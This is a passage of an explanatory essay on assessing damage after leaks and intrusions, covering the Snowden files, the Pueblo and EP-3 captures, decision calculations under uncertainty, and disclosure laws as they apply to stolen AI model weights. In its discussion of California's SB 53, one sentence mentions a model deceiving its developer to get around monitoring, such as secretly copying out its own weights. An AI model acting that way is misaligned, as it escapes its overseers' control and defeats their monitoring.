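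The Washington Times (2013) reported that by the end of August 2013 the British government was assuming the Snowden documents were in foreign hands. In June 2015 the Sunday Times quoted an anonymous source as saying "we have now seen our agents and assets being targeted".

Even proof that Moscow held one of the documents would not show how Moscow got it. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who had worked with some of the files, argued in Schneier on Security's *The Secrecy of the Snowden Documents* (2015) that Russia and China certainly had the documents and had not needed Snowden to get them, because they could have broken into the journalists' computers or into the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ. In reply to a reader, he agreed that thefts from journalists would still be Snowden's fault, because Snowden had taken the documents out of a well-protected network. Schneier's certainty seems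 too strong for an argument about what capable spies would probably have done, and he admitted that he did not know which countries had the files. But his argument matters for a damage assessment, because if Russia had already stolen a document from the NSA, Snowden's copy gave it nothing new, although the NSA would still need to repair the loss.

emptywheel reads the three tiers as evidence on the other side. If the agencies had stopped assessing unpublished documents, it suggests, they had probably listened for years for signs that foreign governments had them and heard nothing. This is possible. The agencies may also have been short of staff, or may have seen little point in a second review while the Department of Defense was reading everything. As with an empty log, the lack of signs is reassuring only if the agencies would probably have noticed one, and a foreign service would have tried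 to hide them. Ignatius asked a senior official repeatedly in 2014 whether Russia or China had changed its behaviour, and the official would not answer.

### The cost of repairs

The committee estimated that dealing with the leak had cost hundreds of millions of dollars by 2016 and would eventually cost billions, and it called this estimate conservative. The review gives no total for all the intelligence agencies because none existed. The closest available figure came from a mid-2015 study by an ODNI analysis group, which estimated what the NSA and the CIA would spend in fiscal years 2016 and 2017 to restore their ability to intercept communications. That amount is classified.

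The study left out spending before and after those two years, the damage to relations with foreign governments and companies, and the time officials spent on the problem instead of other work. It also left out the cost of better security across the government. That last omission is defensible. After the leak, the NSA drew up a list of improvements called "Secure the Net" to correct weaknesses that existed before Snowden used them, and it would have had good reason to correct them even if he had never worked there. Four of the improvements were still unfinished in August 2016, more than three years after the leak.

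Repair costs are also poor evidence of how much was taken. An agency that assumes it lost 1.5 million documents will replace more equipment and abandon more operations than one that assumes it lost 200,000. Snowden's actions caused the resulting cost, but its size depends partly on the assumption, so citing the cost as evidence for the assumption would be circular.

People also disagree about what should count as damage. After Gellman and a colleague reported that the NSA was intercepting traffic between technology companies' data centres, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo began encrypting those links. Gellman concedes that this probably made the NSA's work harder, but asks whether it was damage or a correction of overreach. An NSA assessor has to record the lost access either way, because the directive covers harm to national security. The assessment would not include the gain to the companies'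 customers, which is one reason not to read a damage assessment as a verdict on the whole leak.

### What later years added

The most detailed later official account came in June 2018, when Riechmann reported for the Associated Press that the agencies were finishing their seventh classified assessment. Joel Melstad, a spokesman for the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, said that five agencies had contributed and had observed or verified damage in five categories. He said Snowden's documents had put American personnel or facilities at risk, damaged intelligence collection, exposed collection tools, destabilised partnerships, and exposed operations, capabilities and priorities. Only the damage to collection and partnerships is clearly harm that has already happened, while the other three categories describe risk or exposure that may or may not have led to harm. Melstad gave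 no examples in any category, and Greenwald replied that the NSA had never produced evidence of a single life endangered.

Snowden's lawyer, Ben Wizner, argued that much of the material was already old in 2013 and was unlikely to alert anyone to anything in 2018. Steven Aftergood, a secrecy specialist at FAS, thought that intelligence targets might need years to understand what a disclosure meant for them and adapt, which would give the agencies a reason to keep assessing. Both could be right about different documents, because the name of a surveillance target goes out of date faster than a description of how the NSA intercepts a kind of cable.

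The center's director, Bill Evanina, said in 2018 that journalists had released about 1 per cent of what Snowden took. If he meant 1 per cent of 1.5 million, that is 15,000 documents. This is at least ten times the committee's figure from two years earlier and more than Greenwald said the journalists had received. The Intercept, which Greenwald co-founded, began releasing documents in batches of hundreds in 2016, which might account for some of the increase. Wizner thought the number of published NSA documents was still in the hundreds. Five years after the first article, the two sides disagreed about how many documents were public, even though the published documents could be counted.

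## Choosing between worst-case and probability-weighted assumptions

In its review of the Snowden files, the Department of Defense made the worst-case assumption that he had taken everything he could have taken and that all of it was usable. A probability-weighted estimate instead multiplies the harm in each scenario by its probability and adds the results.

Suppose an agency thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that an intruder took nothing, a 30 per cent chance that they took files whose loss would cost $100 million, and a 10 per cent chance that they took everything, at a cost of $400 million. The worst-case damage estimate is $400 million, while the probability-weighted estimate is $70 million ($30 million from the second scenario plus $40 million from the third).

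The actual loss will be nothing, $100 million or $400 million, never the weighted figure of $70 million. The weighted figure is useful for setting a budget, or for comparing this risk with others that compete for the same money. Someone deciding whether to spend $300 million on a redesign needs the probabilities. The worst case is useful for drawing up a list, such as which passwords to change or which weapons an enemy might have learned to defeat, because leaving an item off can be dangerous and adding one usually does little harm.

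### When a protective measure is worth its cost

A protective measure costs the same whether or not a compromise has happened, but it averts a loss only if one has. If the measure costs C, the avertable loss is L and the probability of compromise is p, then doing nothing costs p × L on average. The measure is therefore worth buying when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C ÷ L.

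Suppose the intruder may have copied the design of a secure radio. Replacing one component would cost $20 million and avert a loss of $400 million if an enemy has the design, so the replacement is justified if the probability of compromise is above 5 per cent (20 ÷ 400). If the only remedy were a complete redesign costing $300 million, the threshold would be 75 per cent. An agency that put the probability at 30 per cent should replace the component but reject the redesign, even though the evidence is the same in both cases.

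A worst-case assumption amounts to setting p at 100 per cent, so the agency would buy any measure that cost less than the loss. It would approve the $300 million redesign even if the true chance of compromise were one in ten, which would make the average loss only $40 million.

The avertable loss is often much smaller than the total loss. New codes, for example, protect only future messages, not those an enemy has already recorded. The rule also treats a 1 per cent chance of losing $400 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $4 million. That is reasonable for a government that makes many such decisions, but a company that would be bankrupted by such a loss should be willing to pay more than $4 million to remove the risk, for the same reason that people insure their houses.

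### Updating on new evidence

The probability of theft should change as evidence comes in, and the likelihood ratio determines by how much. This ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the theft happened, divided by the probability of seeing it if the theft did not happen. The odds of theft are the probability that it happened divided by the probability that it didn't. Multiplying the odds before the evidence by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it.

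Suppose the agency starts with a 20 per cent probability that the intruder copied the radio design. The odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Investigators then find a burst of outgoing traffic on one of the nights when the intruder was active. They estimate that a theft of this kind would produce such a burst 60 per cent of the time, and that backups and software updates would produce one 10 per cent of the time if there were no theft. The likelihood ratio is 60/10, or 6. The new odds are 0.25 × 6, or 1.5, which is a probability of 60 per cent.

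The starting figure of 20 per cent is the weak point. An organisation that has investigated hundreds of intrusions can look up how often the intruders copied data, but one facing its first suspected theft by a foreign government has to guess. It can repeat the calculation with several figures and see whether the decision changes.

| Probability before the evidence | Probability after it | $20 million replacement | $300 million redesign |
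|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | Justified | Not justified |
| 20% | 60% | Justified | Not justified |
| 50% | 86% | Justified | Justified |

The agency can order the component without agreeing on a starting probability. To reach the 75 per cent threshold for the redesign, the starting probability would have to be above one third. It is still hard to judge whether theft was more likely than one in three before anyone saw the traffic, but people can argue about that more usefully than about whether the theft happened.

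The ratio is an estimate too. Investigators can improve the 10 per cent figure by counting how often similar bursts appeared in months when no intruder was on the network. They must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the burst set off two alarms, the second adds almost no new evidence, and multiplying by 6 again would wrongly raise the probability from 60 to 90 per cent.

### Ranges, confidence and paying for more evidence

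An assessor who cannot defend a single number can give a range. If the experts put the probability of compromise between 10 and 40 per cent, the range includes neither of the thresholds for the two decisions about the radio, 5 and 75 per cent, so narrowing it would not change either decision. If a range does include a threshold, the assessor has a reason to look for more evidence.

Assessors should also say how confident they are in their estimate, which is separate from how likely the theft is. Two teams might both put the probability at 30 per cent, one after examining complete traffic logs and the other after a conversation with an administrator. The second team is more likely to revise its figure when better evidence arrives.

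The agency can calculate the value of that evidence in advance. At a 60 per cent chance of theft, it does best to refuse the $300 million redesign and accept an average loss of $240 million. If an investigation could establish for certain whether the theft had happened, the agency would pay for the redesign 60 per cent of the time and pay nothing otherwise, for an average of $180 million. It should therefore spend up to $60 million on the investigation. For the $20 million replacement, the same calculation gives only $8 million, because the agency can buy the part without investigating. These figures assume that the measure would work just as well after the delay. The investigation is worth less if an enemy is studying the design in the meantime.

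Investigations rarely give certainty. An investigation that could move the probability only as far as 50 or 70 per cent would not help the agency decide on the redesign, because the agency would refuse the redesign in either case.

### Rulings on lost cryptographic keys

Military cipher systems are the clearest case in which assuming the worst takes little effort. A cipher machine scrambles messages according to a key, a secret setting that users change on a schedule, often daily. Replacing a key that may have leaked is a small burden compared with the harm of letting an enemy read the messages, so even a slight suspicion is reason enough to replace it.

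The U.S. Air Force's *AFI33-212* (2000), an instruction on reporting problems with cryptographic material, provides three rulings. "Compromise" means that the material is irretrievably lost, or that available information clearly proves that an unauthorised person had the opportunity to obtain it. "Compromise cannot be ruled out" means that the material "could have been made available to an unauthorized person" but there is no clear proof that it was. "No compromise" requires clear proof that it was not.

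The burden of proof therefore falls on anyone who wants to call the material safe. Keys count as compromised if they are lost, if someone believes they were destroyed but cannot document it, or if they turn up again after a period when nobody could vouch for them. They also count as compromised if an unauthorised person had the ability and opportunity to learn their details, whether or not that person looked. If someone who handled keys goes missing, the normal finding is that compromise cannot be ruled out, unless there is evidence of theft, loss or defection.

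Officials must rule or respond within 24 hours if the key is in use or due to come into use within 15 days. They can act this quickly because the instruction treats the ruling and the replacement of keys as separate actions, so a ruling doesn't commit them to replacing the key. They can rule that a key is compromised but decline to replace it if replacement is unwarranted or not feasible. They can also replace a key on the first report and later find that there was no compromise.

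Even cipher keys are sometimes hard to replace. A ship at sea may have no spares, and if only half of a network's members can change keys, the two halves can't communicate. The U.S. Navy's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2017) says the official in charge of a key must consider how many spare editions the users hold, how fast NSA can make more, and how long it will take to notify everyone. While deciding, the official can tell users to send as little as possible. If replacement isn't feasible, the choices are to use uncompromised keys for longer than planned, shut the network down, or keep using the compromised key. The Navy calls the knowing use of a possibly compromised key "precautionary use" and treats it as a last resort, for cases where the next scheduled change will come sooner than an emergency one could, or where changing keys would seriously harm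 operations. Officials therefore consider the disruption that replacement would cause, but in most cases they don't need to calculate a probability.

### The capture of USS *Pueblo*

On 23 January 1968 North Korea captured USS *Pueblo*, an American intelligence ship, and held the crew for eleven months. NSA had to estimate the loss without being able to ask the crew what they had destroyed.

NSA's first estimate, *Possible Damage Resulting from Compromise of Technical or Personnel of the Pueblo*, was optimistic. Analysts inferred from radio messages that the crew had burned material and thrown it overboard, and that most of the keys, perhaps all, were gone. They also described a "worst possible case", in which North Korea had captured everything intact. They thought that even then North Korea could read only the few messages to and from the ship, because the Navy had moved at once to replace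 all the keys.

By May, NSA was telling the United States Intelligence Board, made up of the heads of the intelligence agencies, that it did not know how much had been lost. NSA's director, Marshall Carter, later described the May statement as a judgement "based on a worst case circumstance". After the crew came home, about 40 people from NSA and the Navy questioned them, and Carter sent the board a final assessment in March 1969.

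The crew had done much less damage than the radio messages suggested. According to NSA's *Cryptographic Damage Assessment* (1969), they had 30 to 45 minutes to deal with the cipher equipment. They attacked it with sledgehammers and a fire axe, but the room was too crowded to swing them properly at one set of circuit boards, so they used a smaller hammer on those. They left most of the pieces on the deck and threw only a few circuit boards overboard, through a porthole. For three of the four machine types, North Korea captured the cabinet and chassis of at least one machine almost intact.

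The crew had destroyed some keys but could not say which ones, so NSA presumed that North Korea might have captured all of them. Assessors usually make worst-case assumptions because, as here, they have no inventory of what was lost. Station HYPO's *The Cost of Capture* (2025), an article on a website about naval codebreaking, cites another NSA assessment, which found that up to 80 per cent of the 539 classified documents and pieces of equipment aboard had been compromised.

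On 24 January the Navy's networks were ordered to stop using the main systems whose keys were aboard. New keys protected their traffic from then on, but messages sent between 1 and 24 January remained at risk.

The serious mistake was assuming that the ship's old keys had been destroyed. The ship still had keys from November and December 1967, which many other ships and stations had also used. Navy rules required the custodian to destroy each month's keys by the 15th of the following month, so both sets should have been gone a week before the capture. The Navy had mailed a list authorising the destruction, but the Post Office returned it undelivered. Officials in January 1968 still assumed the keys were gone, because the rules told custodians to go ahead without the list and the *Pueblo*'s custodian was experienced. Nobody reviewed the two months of traffic that the keys could decrypt. When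 the crew revealed almost a year later that the keys had not been destroyed on schedule, much of the broadcast traffic no longer existed, and NSA could not evaluate the damage.

The "worst possible case" of early 1968 therefore understated the potential loss. The analysts had assumed that North Korea captured everything aboard, but they were wrong about what was aboard. A worst-case assumption gives a reliable upper bound only if the inventory is accurate.

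NSA judged that the loss of the *Pueblo*'s machines posed a minimal threat to American communications, because an enemy would also need the keys, which it considered unlikely. It thought that North Korea could not intercept enough traffic to exploit the old keys, but that the Soviet Union could if it had obtained them and could match them to messages it had recorded. However, John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, was selling American keys to the Soviet Union from about the time of the capture, and the FBI did not arrest him until 1985. The assessors had considered only whether the enemy had obtained keys from the *Pueblo*, but the machines' secrecy mattered most if keys were leaking from somewhere else.

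They also had to consider what the crew knew. In NSA's *Assessment of the Impact upon the Cryptologic Effort*, analysts reasoned that the intelligence technicians aboard could together describe worldwide American signals interception, including most of its openly acknowledged sites. This was an upper bound on what the technicians knew, and debriefing could reduce it only so far. The final assessment concluded that the maintenance technicians' answers about the cipher machines had probably saved North Korea three to six months of study, but had given it nothing that it could not eventually have learned from the captured equipment and manuals.

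### The EP-3 in China

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea with an American EP-3E, a propeller aircraft that intercepts radio and radar signals. The damaged EP-3E landed on the Chinese island of Hainan, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017) describes the full damage assessment, which the Navy and NSA finished about three months after the collision. The assessment became public through the Snowden files.

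The U.S. Navy and NSA's *EP-3 Damage Assessment* states at the start that it assumes China would fully exploit what it had captured and use it "to maximum advantage". The assessors interviewed the whole crew, who had already been debriefed once, and promised them that nobody would use their answers for any other purpose. They also examined the recovered aircraft and conducted laboratory tests that repeated some of the crew's attempts at destruction.

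These tests helped the assessors judge whether the crew had destroyed the hard drives in two computers used for analysing signals, which the crew could not establish from memory. China returned both computers with their drives shattered. One, a laptop, showed no damage on the outside. When the laboratory repeated the crew's attack on the other computer, the drive survived. The assessors concluded that China had copied the data from both machines and then broken the drives, and they treated everything on them as compromised. Without the test, the shattered drives could have suggested that the crew had destroyed them. The test made that explanation much less likely. A likelihood ratio measures this kind of change, but the assessors did not calculate one.

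The crew had thrown most of the cipher keys out of the aircraft. Within 15 hours of the landing, the Navy and NSA had replaced all the keys except a worldwide one for the Global Positioning System. The assessors rated the damage to American ciphers as low.

The loss of intelligence equipment was more serious, because its designers had assumed that crews would destroy it before capture. The assessors rated the damage to tactical interception by aircraft and ships as medium, and the damage to all American interception of Chinese signals as low. "Low" meant that the agencies could recover with normal effort, "medium" that they could recover with a concerted effort, and "high" that they probably could not recover. Assessors who assume the worst about the enemy can therefore still rate the damage as low or medium if the owner can repair the loss.

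The assessors did not apply the worst-case assumption everywhere. The crew had badly damaged a third computer, a supervisor's laptop, and the assessors rated the damage from its loss as low, though they admitted they could not rule out that China could recover data from it. Under a strict worst-case rule, they would have treated its files as fully readable. They sensibly judged by probability instead, but a reader told that these were "worst-case assessments" might not notice the change.

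The assessors were highly confident about some items but less confident about electronic media and the crew's personal notes, partly because nobody had kept a detailed inventory of what the aircraft carried. By July 2001 they had seen no change in Chinese communications, and they warned that it might take several years to judge how China was using the material.

### Arguments for and against assuming the worst

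The *Pueblo*'s old keys are good evidence for assuming the worst. Officials reasonably inferred that an experienced custodian had followed the rules, and they were wrong. Assessors have few similar cases to learn from, so their estimates for rare disasters tend to be guesses, and a figure such as "4 per cent" makes a guess look like a measurement. They may also work for the organisation that lost the material, which gives them a reason to guess low. An outsider can check a list of everything aboard a ship more easily than an opinion about how likely each item is to have reached Moscow.

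But a probability-weighted approach would probably have avoided the same mistake. Keeping two months of traffic for later review would presumably have been a small burden compared with the harm from what an enemy might learn from it, so even a 5 per cent chance that the old keys were aboard might have justified keeping it. The officials treated something likely as certain, which is a mistake under either rule.

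The objection that probability estimates give false precision is strongest when a decision depends on a small difference in probability. It is much weaker when the assessor gives a range and shows that every value in it leads to the same decision. Assuming the worst case also means choosing a probability, 100 per cent, which is often less accurate than an estimate.

Assuming the worst also has drawbacks. The Department of Defense reviewed all 1.5 million Snowden documents, which occupied analysts who could have been doing other work. An agency that drops an informer as a precaution certainly loses everything the informer would have reported. When a life is at stake, the threshold for acting should be very low, but it can't be zero, because then no agency could run informers. Assessors who treat every item as lost also can't use the likelihood of exposure to decide what to repair first, since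 they treat an item that an enemy almost certainly has the same as one that it probably never saw.

An adversary could also exploit a habit of always assuming the worst. A foreign service that knew its target had this habit could leave signs of a break-in on a server, copy nothing, and wait for the target to spend millions on replacements.

People also tend to drop the "worst-case" label when they repeat a figure, as they did with the figure of 18 million after the OPM breach. Critics raised similar objections to the Cox Report's worst-case judgements about Chinese espionage. An assessor can reduce this risk by giving the lower bound alongside the worst case, so that anyone who quotes only one has to omit part of the estimate.

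A list of possible harms can be misleading even when assessors know exactly what got out. In December 2005 the New York Times revealed that the government was monitoring Americans' calls and emails without warrants. White House officials had warned the newspaper that publishing would have grave consequences. Three days after the article appeared, NSA finished a damage assessment, which The Intercept later published from the Snowden files. The assessors had a copy of the article with the classified passages marked, so they knew what had been disclosed, but they did not know what terrorists would do with it.

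They thought it "likely" that terrorists would switch from telephones to couriers or the post, and use encryption and code words. They added that terrorists might plant false information. But they reported no sign of the programme in adversaries' communications and named no investigation that the article had harmed.

Eric Lichtblau, one of the two reporters, took this as further confirmation that the story had done no tangible damage. He read too much into a memo written after three days, when terrorists who planned to change their habits might not yet have started. NSA would probably have found nothing that soon whether or not the story did harm, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the evidence should hardly change anyone's mind. The memo does not support the White House's warning any better. "Likely" referred to a change in behaviour, and the memo gives no estimate of how many terrorists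 would change, how much intelligence the agency would lose, or how much of the change would have happened anyway among people who already suspected that the United States was listening.

Steven Aftergood, the secrecy specialist at the Federation of American Scientists, told The Intercept that agencies routinely write such assessments as part of reports asking the Justice Department to consider a criminal investigation. This helps explain why a list of possible harms was enough. The memo ended by recommending that NSA's director request an investigation, and the government later assigned 25 FBI agents and five prosecutors to the case.

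## Deciding what to disclose before the scope is known

Assessors can leave an estimate as a range for months while they look for more evidence, but a company that has found an intruder often has to disclose the intrusion within days, before it knows what was taken. Disclosure laws differ most in which event starts the deadline. It may be the discovery of the incident, a reasonable belief that it happened, a decision that it matters to investors, or an injury. The later that event comes in the sequence from access to harm, the longer a company with poor records can wait to disclose.

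### Discovery of an incident

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must notify its national data protection authority of a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, treat an organisation as aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data, and allow a short investigation first. Unauthorised access is enough, so the organisation doesn't have to establish that anyone copied the data. It can report in stages as facts come in, and must warn the people affected only if the risk to them is high.

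Authorities enforce the 72-hour deadline. The Dutch authority fined Booking.com €475,000 for reporting a breach 22 days late. The company had learned of it on 13 January 2019 and reported it on 7 February. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the limit to 96 hours and requiring a report only when the risk is high.

Since 2013, the American rule on health data, issued under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), has treated any impermissible access to unencrypted patient data as a breach unless the organisation can show a low probability that the data was compromised. To show this, it must consider at least how sensitive and identifiable the data was, who obtained it, whether that person actually acquired or viewed it, and how far the organisation has since reduced the risk. Otherwise it must notify patients without unreasonable delay and no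 later than 60 days after discovery.

A hospital that recovers a stolen laptop can probably show a low probability of compromise if a forensic examination shows that nobody opened the files. A hospital whose server kept no logs usually can't, so it has to notify patients even though it has no evidence of theft. The Air Force's rulings on lost cipher keys place the burden of proof in the same way. In January 2025 the health department proposed tightening HIPAA's separate security rule, but the proposal would not change the presumption of breach.

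### Reasonable belief

The United States has been preparing a general rule that would require companies running critical infrastructure, such as power and telecommunications, to report security incidents. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reports that the final version went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there in November, more than a year after Congress's deadline. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), though companies can do so voluntarily.

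Under the rule CISA proposed in 2024, a company would have to report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. To deal with missing facts, the underlying act requires further reports when substantial new information emerges. The proposal counted a substantial loss of confidentiality as a serious incident, even if no one was hurt. A large AI company might therefore have to report a suspected theft of model weights, if the final rule covers the company. Many commenters wanted a narrower scope.

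### A finding that the incident is material

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, requires listed companies to tell investors about material cyber incidents. An incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A company must disclose the incident under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for announcing important events, within four business days of determining that it is material. The filing must describe the incident's "nature, scope, and timing" and its actual or likely impact, according to Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*.

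The deadline therefore depends on when the company makes its decision, which it must do without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. When it adopted the rule, the SEC (2023) gave the example of a board committee that deliberately puts off its meeting as an unreasonable delay. It also warned that a company should not postpone the decision merely because it does not know the full extent of the incident. If an intruder has reached the company's most valuable information, the company may already know enough to decide.

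A company must file even when it is missing facts. It must state what it has left out and amend the filing within four business days of obtaining the information, as The Art of Service's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Rule* explains. River Financial, a bank holding company, filed under Item 1.05 on 25 June 2026 and amended the filing three times over the next five weeks, according to the guide *Cybersecurity Incidents*.

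A company that has not yet found an incident material can disclose it voluntarily under Item 8.01 of Form 8-K instead of Item 1.05, the mandatory heading for material incidents. SEC staff encouraged this in May 2024 because they thought investors were mistaking minor incidents for material ones. If the company later decides that the incident was material, it must file again under Item 1.05 within four business days, according to Loeb & Loeb's *SEC Director of Corporate Finance Issues Guidance on Disclosure of Cybersecurity*. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counted 41 companies that had disclosed incidents on Form 8-K since April 2024, 26 under Item 8.01 and 15 under Item 1.05.

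Banking associations petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to repeal Item 1.05. In April 2026, the *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), from the securities industry association SIFMA and its allies, asked the SEC to stop requiring annual cybersecurity disclosures as well. River Financial's amendments show that companies were still filing under Item 1.05 that summer.

### Proof of harm: the American laws on model weights

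California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), unauthorised access to model weights, or their modification or exfiltration, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A company could know that a foreign intelligence service had copied its best model and not have to report it. Even if someone were later hurt, the company would have to connect the injury to a copy running on machines it can't monitor.

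The law's 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury doesn't close the gap, because it too applies only to critical safety incidents. One other part of the definition requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That might include a model secretly copying out its own weights, but it would not include theft by a person.

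The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same definition but a shorter deadline, 72 hours after the developer determines or reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. Reasonable belief requires less evidence than proof, but the developer must still believe both that someone accessed or took the weights and that a person was hurt as a result. Illinois legislators sent their governor a similar bill in June 2026, with the same deadline and effective date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

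Both California and New York considered broader wording. The version of the RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025, before the legislature replaced it, covered a theft of weights that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* notes that California added its injury condition in late amendments. Without any threshold, a developer might have to report every time an employee opened the wrong folder. But if a state first hears of a theft after someone has been hurt, it is too late to prevent that injury. New York's original test would have excluded minor incidents just as well without requiring an injury.

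Companies can still break these laws by speaking carelessly. Both forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that tells the public its weights are safe without having checked may be in more legal trouble than one that says nothing. Large developers must also comply with the safety frameworks they publish, so a promise there to tell the government about a theft would become enforceable.

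These laws may not last, because a draft federal bill would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

### The European code for AI models

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the exfiltration of model weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning or reasonably suspecting that their model was involved. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) explains that they must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

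Suspected theft therefore probably has to be reported under the code, even without proof of harm. Some doubt remains because the clause covers breaches that the model's involvement "led to", and a model does nothing when a person copies its weights. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions that the code leaves open. But reading the clause narrowly enough to exclude theft would make the code's mention of stolen weights hard to explain.

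| Rule | Status on 5 December 2026 | First deadline | Does suspected theft of weights trigger it without proved harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | In force | 72 hours from awareness | Usually only if the intruder also reached personal data |
| HIPAA | In force | 60 days from discovery | Only if the intruder also reached patient data |
| US critical infrastructure | Not in force | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Possibly, depending on the final text |
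| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | In force; banks have petitioned for repeal | Four business days from a finding of materiality | Yes, if a listed company finds it material |
| California SB 53 | In force | 15 days from discovery | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | No |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Five days from awareness | Probably |

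(The GDPR entry says "usually" because the European Data Protection Board advised in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. If someone could extract personal data from the weights, stealing them might itself be a breach.)

### What Anthropic's listing changes

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. Item 1.05 now requires it to announce a theft of model weights within four business days of deciding that the theft is material, even if no one has been hurt. It must also describe in its annual reports how it manages cybersecurity risks, and investors can sue if a misleading statement about a breach costs them money. A privately held developer would have none of these duties to public investors. Before the listing, no American rule in the table would have required Anthropic to tell the public about a theft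 of weights.

The rule protects shareholders rather than the people a stolen model might harm. The Associated Press reported that investors valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading. A $2 billion loss from a theft would be about 0.1 per cent of that. Companies also have to consider harm to their reputation and competitive position, so a theft of Anthropic's newest model would almost certainly be material. The theft of an older model might not be, even if that model could still help someone carry out cyberattacks.

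### An invented theft

Suppose a publicly traded AI company has signed the EU code and serves customers in Europe and a hospital in the United States. Early in 2027, when New York's law is in force but the critical-infrastructure rule is still pending, the company finds an intruder's program on a server.

Day 1 is a Monday. The intruder's account could read the weights of the company's newest model, and the logs show that it opened a database of customers' conversations, including some from Europe and some with patient data from the hospital. The GDPR's 72-hour and HIPAA's 60-day notification deadlines start to run. The company doesn't yet have to report that the account could read the weights, but it has to start considering whether the incident is material.

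On day 4, when the 72 hours run out, the company sends the European authority a first report, in which it says it does not know how many conversations the intruder read. The same day, engineers discover that 1.1 terabytes left the server over two nights in the previous month. That is about the size of the weights file, and nobody recognises the destination. The company now suspects theft and has until day 9 to tell the AI Office. It does not have to report to California or New York, because nobody has been hurt.

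On day 15, a Monday, the board decides that the suspected theft is material. The company must file its Form 8-K by Friday, day 19. The filing can state that 1.1 terabytes of data left the network and that the company has not established what the data contained. The board may have trouble justifying waiting eleven days after engineers found the traffic, because it learned little in that time. California's 15-day period would end on day 16, but the company still has no injury to report.

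By day 60 investigators have obtained a backup of the intruder's server and found a third of the weights file on it. This raises the lower bound from nothing to part of the file. The company has four business days to amend its Form 8-K, and it includes the finding in its next update to the AI Office. HIPAA's deadline is the following day. As the hospital's contractor, the company must have told the hospital by then, even if it can't determine which patients' conversations the intruder read. The hospital must notify its patients.

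If investigators had instead found on day 60 that the traffic was a badly labelled backup to a data centre the company rented, the amendment would have reported good news. But investors who sold their shares after day 19 would not have recovered their losses.

### First statements that companies had to correct

Okta, which manages logins for other companies, had to correct an honest mistake about the extent of a breach. In the autumn of 2023 it announced that an intruder in its customer support system had accessed files belonging to 134 customers, fewer than 1 per cent of the total. On 29 November it disclosed that the intruder had also downloaded the names and email addresses of nearly everyone who used that system. Its investigators had recreated a report that the intruder ran, but with a filter applied. When they later noticed that the intruder's file was larger than theirs, they realised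 that the intruder had run the report unfiltered.

In July 2020 Blackbaud, which sells software to charities, announced that a ransomware attacker had not accessed donors' bank details or Social Security numbers. Within days some of its staff learned that the attacker had taken both, but they did not tell senior managers, and the company had no procedure to ensure that they did. Its quarterly report in August omitted the theft and described the loss of such data as something that might happen, leaving the July announcement uncorrected. In 2023 Blackbaud paid the SEC $3 million to settle the case, then agreed to pay $49.5 million to 49 states and the District of Columbia.

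A true statement can also leave out too much. In October 2024 the SEC penalised four companies for how they described intrusions linked to the compromise of SolarWinds software. Unisys, which paid $4 million, had described cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew that intruders had taken gigabytes of its data. Mimecast, an email security company, paid $990,000 because it had disclosed the theft of some of its source code without explaining what kind of code it was or how many encrypted credentials the intruder had also accessed. An AI company that announced the theft of "some model files" would face a similar objection if those files were the weights.

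Two of the five commissioners dissented, accusing the SEC of second-guessing the companies with hindsight. The SEC has since become less aggressive, and in November 2025 it dropped its case against SolarWinds. State authorities may still act, and the payments in the Blackbaud case suggest that they can cost a company more than the SEC does.

### A delay for national security

The US Attorney General can delay an Item 1.05 filing if the disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The danger has to come from the disclosure itself, so a serious theft alone doesn't justify a delay. The first delay lasts up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it.

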